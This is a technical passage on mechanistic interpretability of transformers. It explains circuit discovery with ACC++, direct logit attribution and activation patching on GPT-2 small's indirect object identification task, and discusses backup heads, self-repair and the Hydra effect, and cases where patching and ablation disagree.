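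Each term is a candidate signal: one earlier component writing in one direction that the head reads. ACC++ uses gradients to estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight after the softmax. It then removes the largest candidate and recomputes the weight, repeating both steps until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that caused the head to attend there. A parallel calculation covers the signals at the attended position. ACC++ starts from the components that write to the answer's logit and repeats this process for every head it reaches, which produces a circuit for that one prompt.

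ACC++ finds much smaller circuits than its predecessor because it uses the real attention weight instead of a linear stand-in. On the John and Mary task, the average circuit shrank from 205 components to 85 in GPT-2 small, and from 688 to 87 in Google's Gemma-2 2B. The causal claim is narrower than that of activation patching, because removing the signals is only guaranteed to stop a head from attending to a position. In separate ablations, Franco and colleagues found that the signals often also affected the model's answers. ACC++ doesn't trace what led an MLP layer to write a signal, and the threshold is a rule of thumb.

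Franco and colleagues interpreted the signals by having a language model describe each one from the text where it was strongest. A language model then judged whether the description distinguished that text from random passages. By their statistical criterion, 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B were interpretable. They call these interpretations suggestive because a model did the judging.

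In GPT-2 small, the circuits for individual prompts fall into two clusters, depending on whether the right name comes first or second in the sentence. L9H9 copies the name in both clusters but receives very different signals in each. When the right name comes second, four heads mark it with a feature described as "second item in a parallel pair", and L9H9 attends to the name with that feature. When the right name comes first, that feature doesn't help, and L9H9 uses more general cues about sentence structure. In Pythia-160M, the circuits cluster by surface wording instead.

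This affects the standard experiment on John and Mary. Changing which of them is the giver also changes the position of the correct name, so the clean and corrupted prompts lie in different clusters. Averaging over both versions may therefore merge two mechanisms into one circuit. The list of heads could be correct even if the description of what they pass to each other is wrong for both versions.

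Franco and colleagues found the same mixture of shared heads and different signals across languages. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task use many of the same components. The circuits group first by the order of the names and then by language, and those for Spanish and Portuguese overlap the most. The average difference between two languages' circuits correlates with the languages' syntactic distance (0.83) and with their distance on the language family tree (0.88), though four languages give only six pairs to compare.

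## The full workflow on one task: indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The sentences about John and Mary are examples of indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should predict the name of the recipient, the sentence's indirect object. Wang and colleagues chose the task because it is natural English with a simple solution: list the names, discard whichever appears twice, and output the one that is left. Nanda's TransformerLens notebook uses faster, less rigorous methods, and their results can be checked against the original paper. Because Nanda already knew the paper's answer, the notebook tests whether these methods can reveal the circuit, but not whether someone would have found it without knowing what to look for.

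### Eight prompts

Nanda's notebook takes four sentence frames and makes each person the giver in turn, for a total of eight prompts. Each prompt is 15 tokens long, and the giver's second mention is always at the same position. The logit difference between the right and wrong names ranges from 1.72 to 5.77. The average, 3.55, makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured almost the same average, 3.56, over 100,000 sentences from 15 templates, and the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of them.

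For the corrupted run, Nanda swaps the two prompts in each frame but keeps the original answers. The corrupted set is therefore the same eight prompts in a different order, so its average logit difference must be −3.55, the negative of the clean average. The gap between the two runs is 7.10, so a patch that raises the logit difference by 1 scores 0.14.

In every frame, the logit difference is larger when the right name comes second in the opening clause. Those four prompts average 4.55, while the other four average 2.56. Either word order or preferences for particular names could explain this, because the notebook never reverses the two names within a frame. Wang and colleagues' templates include both orders. Franco and colleagues found that L9H9 receives different signals depending on whether the right name comes first or second, which suggests that word order plays some part.

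### Finding the heads that write the name

Before running any experiments, Nanda considers how a transformer could do the task. A head at the last token could attend to names, but it would have trouble counting them, because attending 0.3 to each of two Johns has the same effect as attending 0.6 to one. The second "John" is a better place to detect the repetition, because a head there only has to find an earlier copy of the current token. Another head could then move the result to the last token.

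He sees two ways the model could use that result. It could collect all the names at the last token and delete the repeated one, which would probably take an MLP layer. Or it could stop a name-copying head from attending to the repeated name, so the head copies only the other one. DLA can help decide between these. Large direct contributions from MLP layers would favour the first, and large contributions from heads that attend to "Mary" would favour the second.

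The results favour the second. The MLP layers contribute little, and the largest contributions come from the late heads already described. L9H6 and L9H9 push towards the right name, while L10H7 and L11H10 push against it. L9H9 alone contributes 2.99, compared with a total of 3.55 for the whole model. According to the notebook, L10H7 makes the wrong name seven times more likely, which corresponds to a contribution of about −1.9.

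Nanda then looks at the attention patterns of the top three positive and top three negative heads on the first prompt. Both kinds attend from the last token to "Mary", so they read from the same place and must differ in what they write. Nanda infers from this that the positive heads copy the name, but doesn't test it in the notebook. The evidence for copying comes from the paper's copy scores, which were above 95% for the three heads that Wang and colleagues call name movers.

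So DLA shows how the answer reaches the logits, but not why these heads attend to "Mary" instead of "John". Activation patching can be used to find the components that determine where they attend.

### Following the information through the layers

Nanda next patches the residual stream at the start of each of the 12 layers and at each of the 15 positions, which takes 180 runs. He correctly predicts beforehand that patching the last token will matter a lot in late layers and not at all in early ones. Until layer 7, restoring the stream at the second "John" recovers nearly all of the clean behaviour. Over layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the last token.

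Ten of the 15 positions come before the word that differs between the two prompts, so two thirds of the map had to be zero. Those positions include the first two names, so the map provides no evidence about how the model processes these names.

The residual stream map shows when the information moves but not what moves it, so Nanda patches the output of every attention layer and every MLP layer at each position, which takes another 360 runs. Early attention layers matter at the second "John", and later ones matter at the last token. Attention layers 7 and 8 have a substantial effect, even though almost all of the direct contribution to the score came from layer 9. This suggests these two layers carry information about the repeated name to the last token, where heads in later layers can use it.

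Patching one MLP layer at a time has little effect, except for the first layer, MLP 0, which has a large effect at the second "John". Nanda thinks it would be a mistake to conclude from this that MLP 0 detects the repeated name, because MLP 0 matters on almost any task in GPT-2 small. His best guess is that it extends the embedding, and that later layers mostly identify a token by reading MLP 0's output instead of the embedding itself. If so, restoring MLP 0 at the changed word is nearly the same as changing the word back, and will have a large effect on any task that depends on that word.

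Nanda suspects that the model does this because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which are different jobs, but he calls his evidence only suggestive. McDougall and colleagues similarly treat MLP 0's output as the model's "effective embedding" in their study of L10H7.

The search has now narrowed to attention layers up to layer 6 at the second "John", and layers 7 and above at the last token. Each layer contains 12 heads, and the results so far don't show which ones are responsible.

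### Narrowing the layers to ten heads

Nanda then patches the output of each of the 144 heads, at all positions at once. Besides the late heads that DLA had already found, this identifies three heads in the middle of the network (L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10) and three earlier ones (L3H0, L5H5 and L6H9). DLA had missed all six because the earlier three act at the second "John" and the middle three act mainly by changing where the late heads attend.

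Two more sweeps take 144 runs each. One patches only each head's values, and the other patches only its attention pattern. Nanda found the map of value patches hard to read until he plotted each head's value effect against the effect of patching its whole output. The plot separates the early and late heads, which depend on their attention patterns, from the middle heads, which depend on their values.

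The notebook then sorts ten heads into three groups by layer:

- The early heads are L3H0, L5H5 and L6H9.
- The middle heads are L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10.
- The late heads are L9H9, L10H7 and L11H10.

L7H3 appears for the first time in this summary. L9H6 is missing from it, despite its large direct contribution.

Nanda hypothesises that the early heads detect which name occurs twice, the middle heads move this information to the last token, and the late heads use it to avoid the repeated name. The attention patterns mostly fit this hypothesis. On the first prompt, the middle heads attend from the last token to the second "John", and the late heads attend from the last token to "Mary". L3H0 attends from the second "John" to the first, as a head that detects repeated names should. The other two early heads attend to the word after the first "John", which Nanda had not expected.

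All of this patching takes 972 runs: 180 for the residual stream, 360 for layers and 432 for heads. Each run processes all eight prompts together, so this amounts to 7,776 single-prompt passes. Nanda could have skipped the 360 runs that patched positions before the changed word, because they could not have had any effect. Path patching takes more computation. Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 prompt pairs, and testing one sender takes two passes per pair after the initial runs. One sweep over all 144 heads therefore takes more than 57,600 passes, and they needed several sweeps.

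The extra computation gives information about how components are connected. Without it, Nanda infers which components feed which from the order of the layers, the positions that matter and the attention patterns. It is also unclear at this point whether the middle heads pass on the repeated name, its location in the sentence, or both.

### The published circuit

Wang and colleagues started with path patching from each head to the logits instead of DLA. Removing the information carried by L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 greatly reduced the logit difference, while removing the information carried by L10H7 or L11H10 greatly increased it. Both methods found mostly the same late heads, although Nanda does not single out L10H0.

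They then asked what controls the attention of the three name movers. The copy scores suggested that the values just hold the name, so they set the values aside. They also set aside the keys at "Mary", because that name comes early in the sentence. Those keys can't reflect who the giver is, since attention only runs backwards and the giver's second mention comes later. That left the queries at the last token. Path patching into the queries picked out L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10, the same four middle heads as in Nanda's list.

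Patching all four heads at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues therefore named the four S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, the giver. On average, these heads put 0.51 of their attention on the second mention of the giver.

Their values mattered most, which agrees with Nanda's value patches. Four heads influence those values from the second "John". L0H1 and L3H0 attend to the first "John", and L5H5 and L6H9 attend to the token after it. The latter two behave like induction heads, which rely on previous-token heads. Path patching into their keys at the token after the first "John" found L2H2 and L4H11, which both attend mainly to the previous token.

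*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) supports this last connection. It tests each of the 28,512 possible links through queries, keys and values between GPT-2's attention heads, and keeps the 1,051 that pass a statistical threshold. For every induction head, L4H11 ranks highest among the heads that write to its keys. An algorithm that groups the heads by their links puts the induction heads and two of the three name movers in the same community.

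Three more heads, L0H10, L5H8 and L5H9, affect the keys of the S-inhibition heads. These three attend less sharply than the others. L5H8, for example, gives less than 0.1 of its attention to the token after the first "John", though only the start token gets more. Wang and colleagues suggest that the three heads strengthen the signal by making the S-inhibition heads attend more to the second "John". L0H1 and L3H0 also influence the keys, but their effect there is the opposite of their effect through the values. An ordinary patching score for either head would combine its helpful and harmful effects into one number.

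The complete circuit has seven classes of heads:

| Class | Heads | Main attention | Effect | Picked out by Nanda's DLA or patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | From the token after the first "John" to the first "John" | Lets induction heads find that token | None |
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | From the second "John" to the first | Signals the repetition and where the first copy is | L3H0 |
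| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | From the second "John" to the token after the first | Same as the duplicate-token heads | L5H5, L6H9 |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | From the last token to the second "John" | Turns the name movers away from "John" | All four |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | From the last token to "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" | L9H6, L9H9 |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | From the last token to "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" | Both |
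| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Varies | Takes over when the name movers are missing | None |

The list has changed over time. An earlier abstract by Wang and colleagues gives 28 heads, also in seven classes. Nanda notes that the latest version of the paper adds L9H0 as a backup name mover and removes L11H3. Which heads count as backups depends on a 2% threshold. Wang and colleagues call this threshold arbitrary and report that changing it makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour.

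### How the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers

An S-inhibition head adds its output to the residual stream at the last token, and the name movers compute their queries from that stream. To make a name mover attend less to "John", this output has to reduce the match between the name mover's query and the key at "John". Attention weights come from a softmax, so lowering that score by 2 relative to the score for "Mary" would multiply the ratio of attention on "Mary" to attention on "John" by about 7.4. The name mover then copies more of "Mary" and less of "John", without any change to its OV matrix.

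The output could identify "John" by token or by position. A token signal would contain the name, so the name movers would attend less to "John" wherever it appeared. A position signal would contain the location of the first "John", so they would attend less to whatever name was there. The notebook's prompts can't distinguish the two signals, because changing the giver changes both.

Wang and colleagues separated them by taking the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences and patching them into the original one. Suppose the original is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The altered sentences then work like this:

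- Replacing John and Mary with two unrelated people, in the same roles, keeps the position signal but makes the token signal irrelevant.
- Reversing the first two names, so that the sentence opens with "Mary and John" and John still gives the bag, keeps the token signal and inverts the position signal.
- Making Mary the giver inverts both.

Combining these changes gives six conditions, including the original. This table shows the average logit difference in each:

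| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting only the position signal is enough to give the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. Inverting only the token signal roughly halves the logit difference, but the right name still has the higher logit. When both are inverted, the name movers attend to the first "John" and copy it, and the logit difference favours "John" by almost as much as it had favoured "Mary".

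Wang and colleagues summarise these results with a simple sum:

$$\Delta \approx 2.31\,s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $s_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, while $s_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, unrelated or inverted name. By this measure, the position signal has more than twice the effect of the token signal. The formula fits fairly well, but all six measured values are higher than it predicts, by 0.28 on average, so adding a constant would improve the fit. The values may be higher because the rest of the model still processes the original sentence and slightly favours the right name through other routes.

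The two signals seem to have different sources. When Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences where the repeated name was in different positions, the logit difference dropped at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Patching in outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same positions produced less than 8% of that drop. The earlier heads therefore provide the position of the first "John" but hardly any information about which name it is. The S-inhibition heads probably get the name directly from the second "John", since they attend to it and the residual stream there includes the token's own embedding.

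It is less clear what the position signal represents. Taking the S-inhibition outputs from sentences with longer introductions left the average logit difference almost unchanged, at 3.57 compared with 3.56, so the signal doesn't seem to encode an absolute position. Wang and colleagues expect it to be mostly the distance between the two mentions of the giver. But a longer introduction changes neither that distance nor the order of the two names, so the signal could instead encode whether the giver came first or second. The feature that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair" fits that alternative better. Adding words between the clauses could separate the two explanations, because it would change the distance but not the order.

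### What the quick version missed

In the notebook, DLA and patching identified 11 of the 26 heads, counting L9H6. These include at least one head from every class except the previous-token heads and the backup name movers. Nanda left out most of the minor heads because he chose to focus on the largest effects.

Patching between these prompts could not have revealed the role of the previous-token heads, however many prompts of the same kind we added. These heads write at the token after the first "John", which comes before the changed word, so their output there is identical in both runs. Wang and colleagues could find them because they replaced all of the names, which changes what the heads write in the opening clause.

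The backup name movers contribute little until the main name movers are removed, so neither DLA nor patching on the intact model gives much reason to look for them.

Other fast methods miss different heads. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) tested edge attribution patching, which applies the gradient estimate to connections between components. This method gave the S-inhibition heads low scores and lost some of them when it had to produce a very small circuit. The paper attributes this to the way the heads work together, since each looks unimportant on its own. It therefore uses the gradient estimate only to discard the least promising connections, and a slower pruning method to choose among the rest. This kept all four S-inhibition heads. Nanda's ordinary patching had also found them, so running the real interventions seems to have been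 worth the extra time here.

Even the full circuit leaves out heads that affect the prediction on some sentences. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, examined prompts on which GPT-2 small predicts the wrong name. In one case, the model predicted "Courtney" instead of "Sara", but the 26-head circuit did not reproduce the mistake. Restoring heads from outside the circuit brought the mistake back by changing the S-inhibition heads and the queries of the name movers. This suggests that the S-inhibition heads have more varied inputs than the seven classes imply, at least on sentences where the model fails.

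### Induction heads and MLP layers

The notebook's label for the early heads described their function correctly but didn't explain how they worked. Nanda had expected heads that attend from the second "John" to the first. To find out why L5H5 and L6H9 attend instead to the word after the first "John", he ran the model on an ordinary sentence repeated twice and saw the induction pattern in both heads. One line of the notebook mistakenly gives the pair as L5H0 and L6H9. Its code selects heads 65 and 81, counting through the layers in order. With 12 heads per layer, these are L5H5 and L6H9, the same two heads as in the paper.

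An induction head's attention depends on the position of the earlier copy of the token, so its output can carry a position signal. Wang and colleagues didn't investigate how the heads encode that signal. They found that the induction and duplicate-token heads both write directly to the S-inhibition heads. Nanda warns that the paper's diagram can give the false impression that one kind feeds the other.

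GPT-2 small has many induction heads that this task doesn't use, and Nanda says he has no idea why. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) offer a partial answer in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions, many of which people can interpret. They found that some induction heads specialise in long repeated passages and others in short ones. The John and Mary sentences repeat only one name before the model has to detect the repetition, so heads that need a longer match would have little to respond to. That would explain why the task uses only some induction heads, though this is a guess.

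Kissane and colleagues also inspected the ten directions most strongly associated with each of the model's 144 heads and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. It would therefore not be surprising if L5H5 continued repeated text in one context and located a repeated name in another.

The patching results for MLP layers need similar care. Wang and colleagues found, as Nanda did, that removing a single MLP layer matters much only for MLP 0, where it gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. But removing all the other MLP layers together has the same effect, with a logit difference of −1.1. Wang and colleagues left every MLP layer in place when they tested their circuit, so the 26 heads do the task only together with MLP layers whose role nobody had explained.

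## When the stages disagree

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once on the John and Mary task, the logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.2. According to direct logit attribution (DLA), these heads write most of the answer, so removing them should have destroyed most of the behaviour.

### Backup name movers

To find out what had compensated for the loss, Wang and colleagues repeated path patching to the logits with the name movers removed. They found that other heads now had large direct effects, and called the top eight backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these behave much like name movers, and two attend equally to both names and copy both. One mostly attends to the first "John" and copies it, and the last seems to track the subjects of clauses and copies the second "John".

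DLA and ablation are both right here. DLA shows that the name movers make most of the direct contribution to the answer in the intact model, and ablation shows that other heads produce the answer once the name movers are removed. An explanation of how GPT-2 small arrives at "Mary" should include the name movers, even though the model still gives that answer without them.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap. Removing the three name movers changed the logit margin, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Ablating one head at a time therefore underestimates the importance of both groups, because the backups compensate for missing name movers and have little effect while the name movers are present.

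Their method for finding backups starts with a set of heads $S$ that the researcher already knows about. It scores every other head $u$ by how much its importance grows once $S$ is gone:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\text{removing } u \text{ after } S) - \mathcal{E}(\text{removing } u \text{ alone})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures how far a removal shifts the model's whole output distribution. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero. With the name movers as $S$, a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. The best score computed from the intact model alone, a version of AtP\* with GradDrop, ranks the backup higher 66.5% of the time. The first ranking still places some other heads above backups, and its average precision is only 0.557 because just 8 of the 141 candidate heads are backups.

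Gong and colleagues also checked whether any comparable damage would reveal the same heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. Using these sets as $S$ gave 40%, slightly worse than guessing, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

On a task with two known answers, a simpler option is to recompute each head's DLA after the ablation and look for increases. This separated the backups even better, at 97.1%, but the result is partly circular because Wang and colleagues identified the backups in much the same way.

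### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was responsible. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which would favour networks with backup components. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. So dropout can't be the general cause, though it may contribute in models trained with it.

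In "The Hydra Effect", researchers gave a language model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. On each prompt, they replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts, using 15 substitutes to average out noise. They then compared the direct contribution of every later layer before and after the replacement. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers named this effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

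They measured this compensation across all prompts by adding up the changes in the later layers' direct contributions and comparing the total with the removed layer's contribution. In the middle layers, the changes made up for about 70% of what was removed. The two quantities were most closely related at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance.

Later layers compensated in two ways. Attention layers added more to the logit of the top token, and MLP layers, which had been lowering that logit, lowered it less. The MLP layers' share of the compensation grew with depth, and at layer 23 they accounted for almost all of it.

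These two sources have different implications for DLA. Suppose a head adds 2 to the score and a later component responds to its removal in one of two ways:

| Response | Later component before removal | Later component after removal | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over | 0 | 1.4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Stops opposing | −1.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

In both cases, the head's DLA is 2 and its ablation effect is 0.6. If the later component takes over when the head is ablated, the head supplies the whole score in the intact model, and ablation understates its role. If the later component instead stops opposing the head, it was cancelling 1.4 of the head's contribution in the intact model, so 0.6 is a fair measure of the head's net effect. The two cases can be told apart by the later component's DLA on the intact run, which is negative only in the second.

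Negative name movers behave as in the second case. McDougall and colleagues use copy suppression to explain part of the backup behaviour on the John and Mary task. When the name movers no longer predict "Mary", L10H7 has less of a prediction to suppress.

### Self-repair of single heads

Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead removed single heads, one at a time, on a broad sample of training text. For Pythia-1B, the sample was a million tokens. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and defined self-repair as the part of the change in the right token's logit that the head's own direct effect doesn't explain:

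$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 disappears and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3$.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair in every model family tested, but it was incomplete on average and very noisy. For the same head, self-repair could be nearly absent on one token and exceed the head's original contribution on the next, so that removing the head improved the prediction. A fixed percentage, such as "late heads are 70% repaired", therefore doesn't fit these results.

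Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed some repair. Attention and MLP layers run in parallel in that model, so only the final normalisation comes after the last heads. It must therefore produce the repair, through the shrinking divisor described earlier. Among the 2% of tokens where one Pythia-160M head contributed most, the divisor shrank on 90.66% under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

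Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They had to clip each token's value to between 0 and 100% to get this figure, which they treat as a rough indication. The figure is for a raw logit, and the effect on a logit difference would usually be smaller.

The rest of the repair comes from later components. In the final MLP layer, a few neurons often account for much of it, mostly because their output, which normally counteracts the head's, weakens once the head is removed. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens tested. But the neurons responsible vary with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens. A researcher therefore can't list a head's backup neurons once and reuse the list on other prompts.

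Rushing and Nanda favour iterative inference as the explanation for why some heads can take over when another is missing. On this account, each layer takes the current state as a rough prediction and improves it. Once an early head has copied the right name, later heads have no copying left to do, but if that head is missing, the stream still contains the information that a name is needed, and a later head can respond to it. As evidence, they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began copying names. They also saw the backups copying names in ordinary text.

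The explanation doesn't cover every head. Rushing and Nanda have the informal impression that previous-token and induction heads are not repaired. McGrath and colleagues offer another conjecture, that training occasionally breaks components and so rewards robustness, but neither paper tests that idea.

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is only a moderate problem for finding circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest. A head that loses 70% of a very large ablation effect to self-repair will still stand out. They acknowledge that repair may be complete on narrow sets of prompts, and it is nearly complete on the John and Mary task, where the drop is 5%. They suggest freezing LayerNorm, avoiding zero ablation, or using path patching, which can hold the later heads at their original values.

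### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later components always respond to an earlier component's signal in a fixed proportion, rather than being switched on when that component is removed. An ordinary ablation can't test this because it gives only two points, with the component present and with it absent, so they varied the signal gradually.

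Their task was to judge statements true or false, using pairs that differ in one detail. In each of four instruction-tuned models (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families), they found one or two neurons that carry slightly more than half of the verdict. They set these neurons to values along a scale $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal value, 0 is halfway between the values for the true and false versions, and −1 is the value for the opposite version. At each setting, they measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the verdict, and fitted a line:

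$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, because it contributes more to the right verdict as the original signal weakens. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at signal strengths of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. The median error was no more than 9% of each component's range. One Gemma neuron's contribution rose from −2.1 to +3.9 as they weakened and then reversed the signal.

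This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for these components. But a straight line fits both responses in the table above. The component that takes over has $\text{own} = 1.4$ and $\gamma = -1.4$, so it contributes 0 at $\lambda = 1$ and 1.4 at $\lambda = 0$. The component that stops opposing has the same slope but $\text{own} = 0$, so its contribution goes from −1.4 to 0. We therefore can't tell from a negative slope alone whether a component contributed nothing in the intact model or opposed the answer.

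Ahmad and colleagues also tested the John and Mary circuit. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could affect followed the line, all with negative slopes. This suggests that many of the backup heads respond gradually, but leaves three heads unexplained. They attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation, much less than Rushing and Nanda's figure. The two measurements use different tasks and denominators, and Ahmad and colleagues score a difference between answers instead of a raw logit.

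### High patching score, small ablation effect

A head can also restore the behaviour when patched into the corrupted run but make little difference when removed from the clean one. This usually happens because several heads are redundant, as in the OR case described earlier.

However, the same pattern can arise without redundancy if the two experiments use different replacement values. Suppose a head contributes 1 to a clean score of 4 and −3 to a corrupted score of −4, and the rest of the model adds an amount that doesn't depend on the head's output. Patching the head's clean output into the corrupted run raises the score by 4, half of the gap. Zero ablation on the clean run lowers the score by 1, a quarter of the clean score. Noising, which replaces the head's clean output with its corrupted one, would lower it by 4, again half the gap. It is therefore worth repeating the ablation as noising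 with the same pair of prompts before inferring redundancy.

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, report a disagreement of this kind in a transformer that makes predictions from tables of numbers. TabPFN-2.5 reads a set of labelled rows and predicts the label of a new row. The regression version has 18 layers, with three heads per layer in the part that combines information across columns. In their simpler test, the label was $a \times b + c$, and the corrupted run used shifted inputs. They report effects in standard deviations (σ):

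| Head number | Largest patching effect | Largest ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.228σ at layer 13 | 0.015σ at layer 13 |
| 1 | 0.196σ at layer 12 | 0.016σ at layer 12 |
| 2 | 0.228σ at layer 6 | 0.076σ at layer 0 |

Gupta and colleagues describe head 2 as most necessary at layer 0 and most restorable at layer 6. Heads with the same number in different layers normally have separate weights, so this is better read as a comparison between two components, L0H2 and L6H2. Patching L6H2 has as large an effect as patching any other head in the table, but ablating it does at most about a fifth as much damage as ablating L0H2, probably because other components carry the same information by layer 6 on a normal run.

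L0H2 shows the opposite pattern. As a first-layer head, it may supply something that every later layer needs and that is the same in both runs, so ablation would remove it but patching couldn't reveal it. Restoring L0H2 also leaves the shifted input in the residual stream, where later layers can still read it. Gupta and colleagues didn't test these explanations. Ablating L6H2 together with other heads that patch well would test the explanation for L6H2, and using a different corruption would help with L0H2.

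They also found that patching the whole residual stream restored about 100% of the prediction at every layer. Any network would give this result, because replacing the entire stream with its clean value makes everything after it identical to the clean run. The result therefore doesn't support their interpretation that the information is widely distributed. Only patches to part of the stream can show where the information is.

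The pattern changed on a second task, where the label was the square of the sum of 50 inputs. Head 2's largest ablation effect moved to layer 16 (0.074σ), with a nearly equal one at layer 0 (0.066σ). Its largest patching effect, at layer 13, moved the prediction 18.5% of the gap in the wrong direction. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the two runs had diverged too far by that layer for a clean activation to fit into the corrupted computation. They don't claim that either pattern is general, since they tested only two artificial datasets.

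### When a clean patch removes the problem

Sometimes the behaviour of interest occurs only in the corrupted run. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) studied prompts in which one worked example contradicts the others. A prompt might give 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8, 7 ? 2 = 5 and 9 ? 4 = 13, then ask for 6 ? 3. The third example fits subtraction and the others fit addition. Across four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models and two such tasks, a single bad example reduced accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58. On the arithmetic task, when the bad example changed Qwen3-4B's answer from right to wrong, the wrong answer followed the bad example's rule 81% of the time.

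Jiao and colleagues think the models first encode both rules and then choose between them. Simple classifiers trained on the residual stream could detect both rules in the early and middle layers, while the logit lens showed a clear preference only in late layers. They argue that activation patching is the wrong tool for finding the heads responsible for the bad choice. The clean prompt has no contradiction, so patching in the clean output of an early head that passes on the bad example removes the conflict that later heads would otherwise have to resolve. The answer recovers, and the early head gets a high score even though it played no part in choosing between the rules.

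They used DLA instead. Let $D_h$ be head $h$'s direct contribution to the logit of the right rule minus that of the wrong one. Their susceptibility score is the drop in this contribution when one example is bad:

$$s_h = D_h^{\text{clean}} - D_h^{\text{conflict}}$$

The highest-scoring heads were mostly in late layers. Masking five of them improved accuracy on the conflicting prompts by a relative 10.33% for Qwen3-0.6B, but by only 1.30% for Llama-3.1-8B, with an uncertainty of 1.43. Masking random heads made accuracy worse. These ablations are useful evidence because they leave the bad example in place, although the effect is uneven across models.

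The objection to patching holds when whole heads are patched from a prompt without a conflict. An early head can then score highly because it helps transmit the bad example, even if it doesn't resolve the conflict. Path patching to the logits avoids this problem because it blocks the routes through later heads. It would give almost the same ranking as Jiao and colleagues' method. If we patch a head's clean output into the conflict run along the direct route only, with the LayerNorm divisor fixed and no change in the MLP layers, the score changes by exactly $D_h^{\text{clean}} - D_h^{\text{conflict}}$.

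Both methods also fail to distinguish a late head that chooses the wrong rule from one that copies an earlier head's choice, because the late head's direct contribution drops by the same amount either way. Path patching into the head's query, key and value inputs could help separate these cases by showing whether those inputs already favour the wrong rule.

Another option is a pair of prompts that both contain a conflict. Of five examples, two could fit addition and two subtraction, while the fifth fits addition in one prompt and subtraction in the other. Changing the fifth example would then change the majority without removing the conflict. Early patches at that example would still score highly, because it differs between the prompts, but patches at the final position could show where the model combines the conflicting evidence. This would work only if the model followed the majority on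 both prompts, which is far from certain given how easily one bad example misleads it. Jiao and colleagues report neither experiment.

### Patching a direction instead of a component

Researchers sometimes patch only one direction within an activation, hoping to isolate a single piece of information. This can produce a large effect through a route that the network doesn't use. Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) with a network that has three hidden units. On input $x$, the units have the values

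$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x$$

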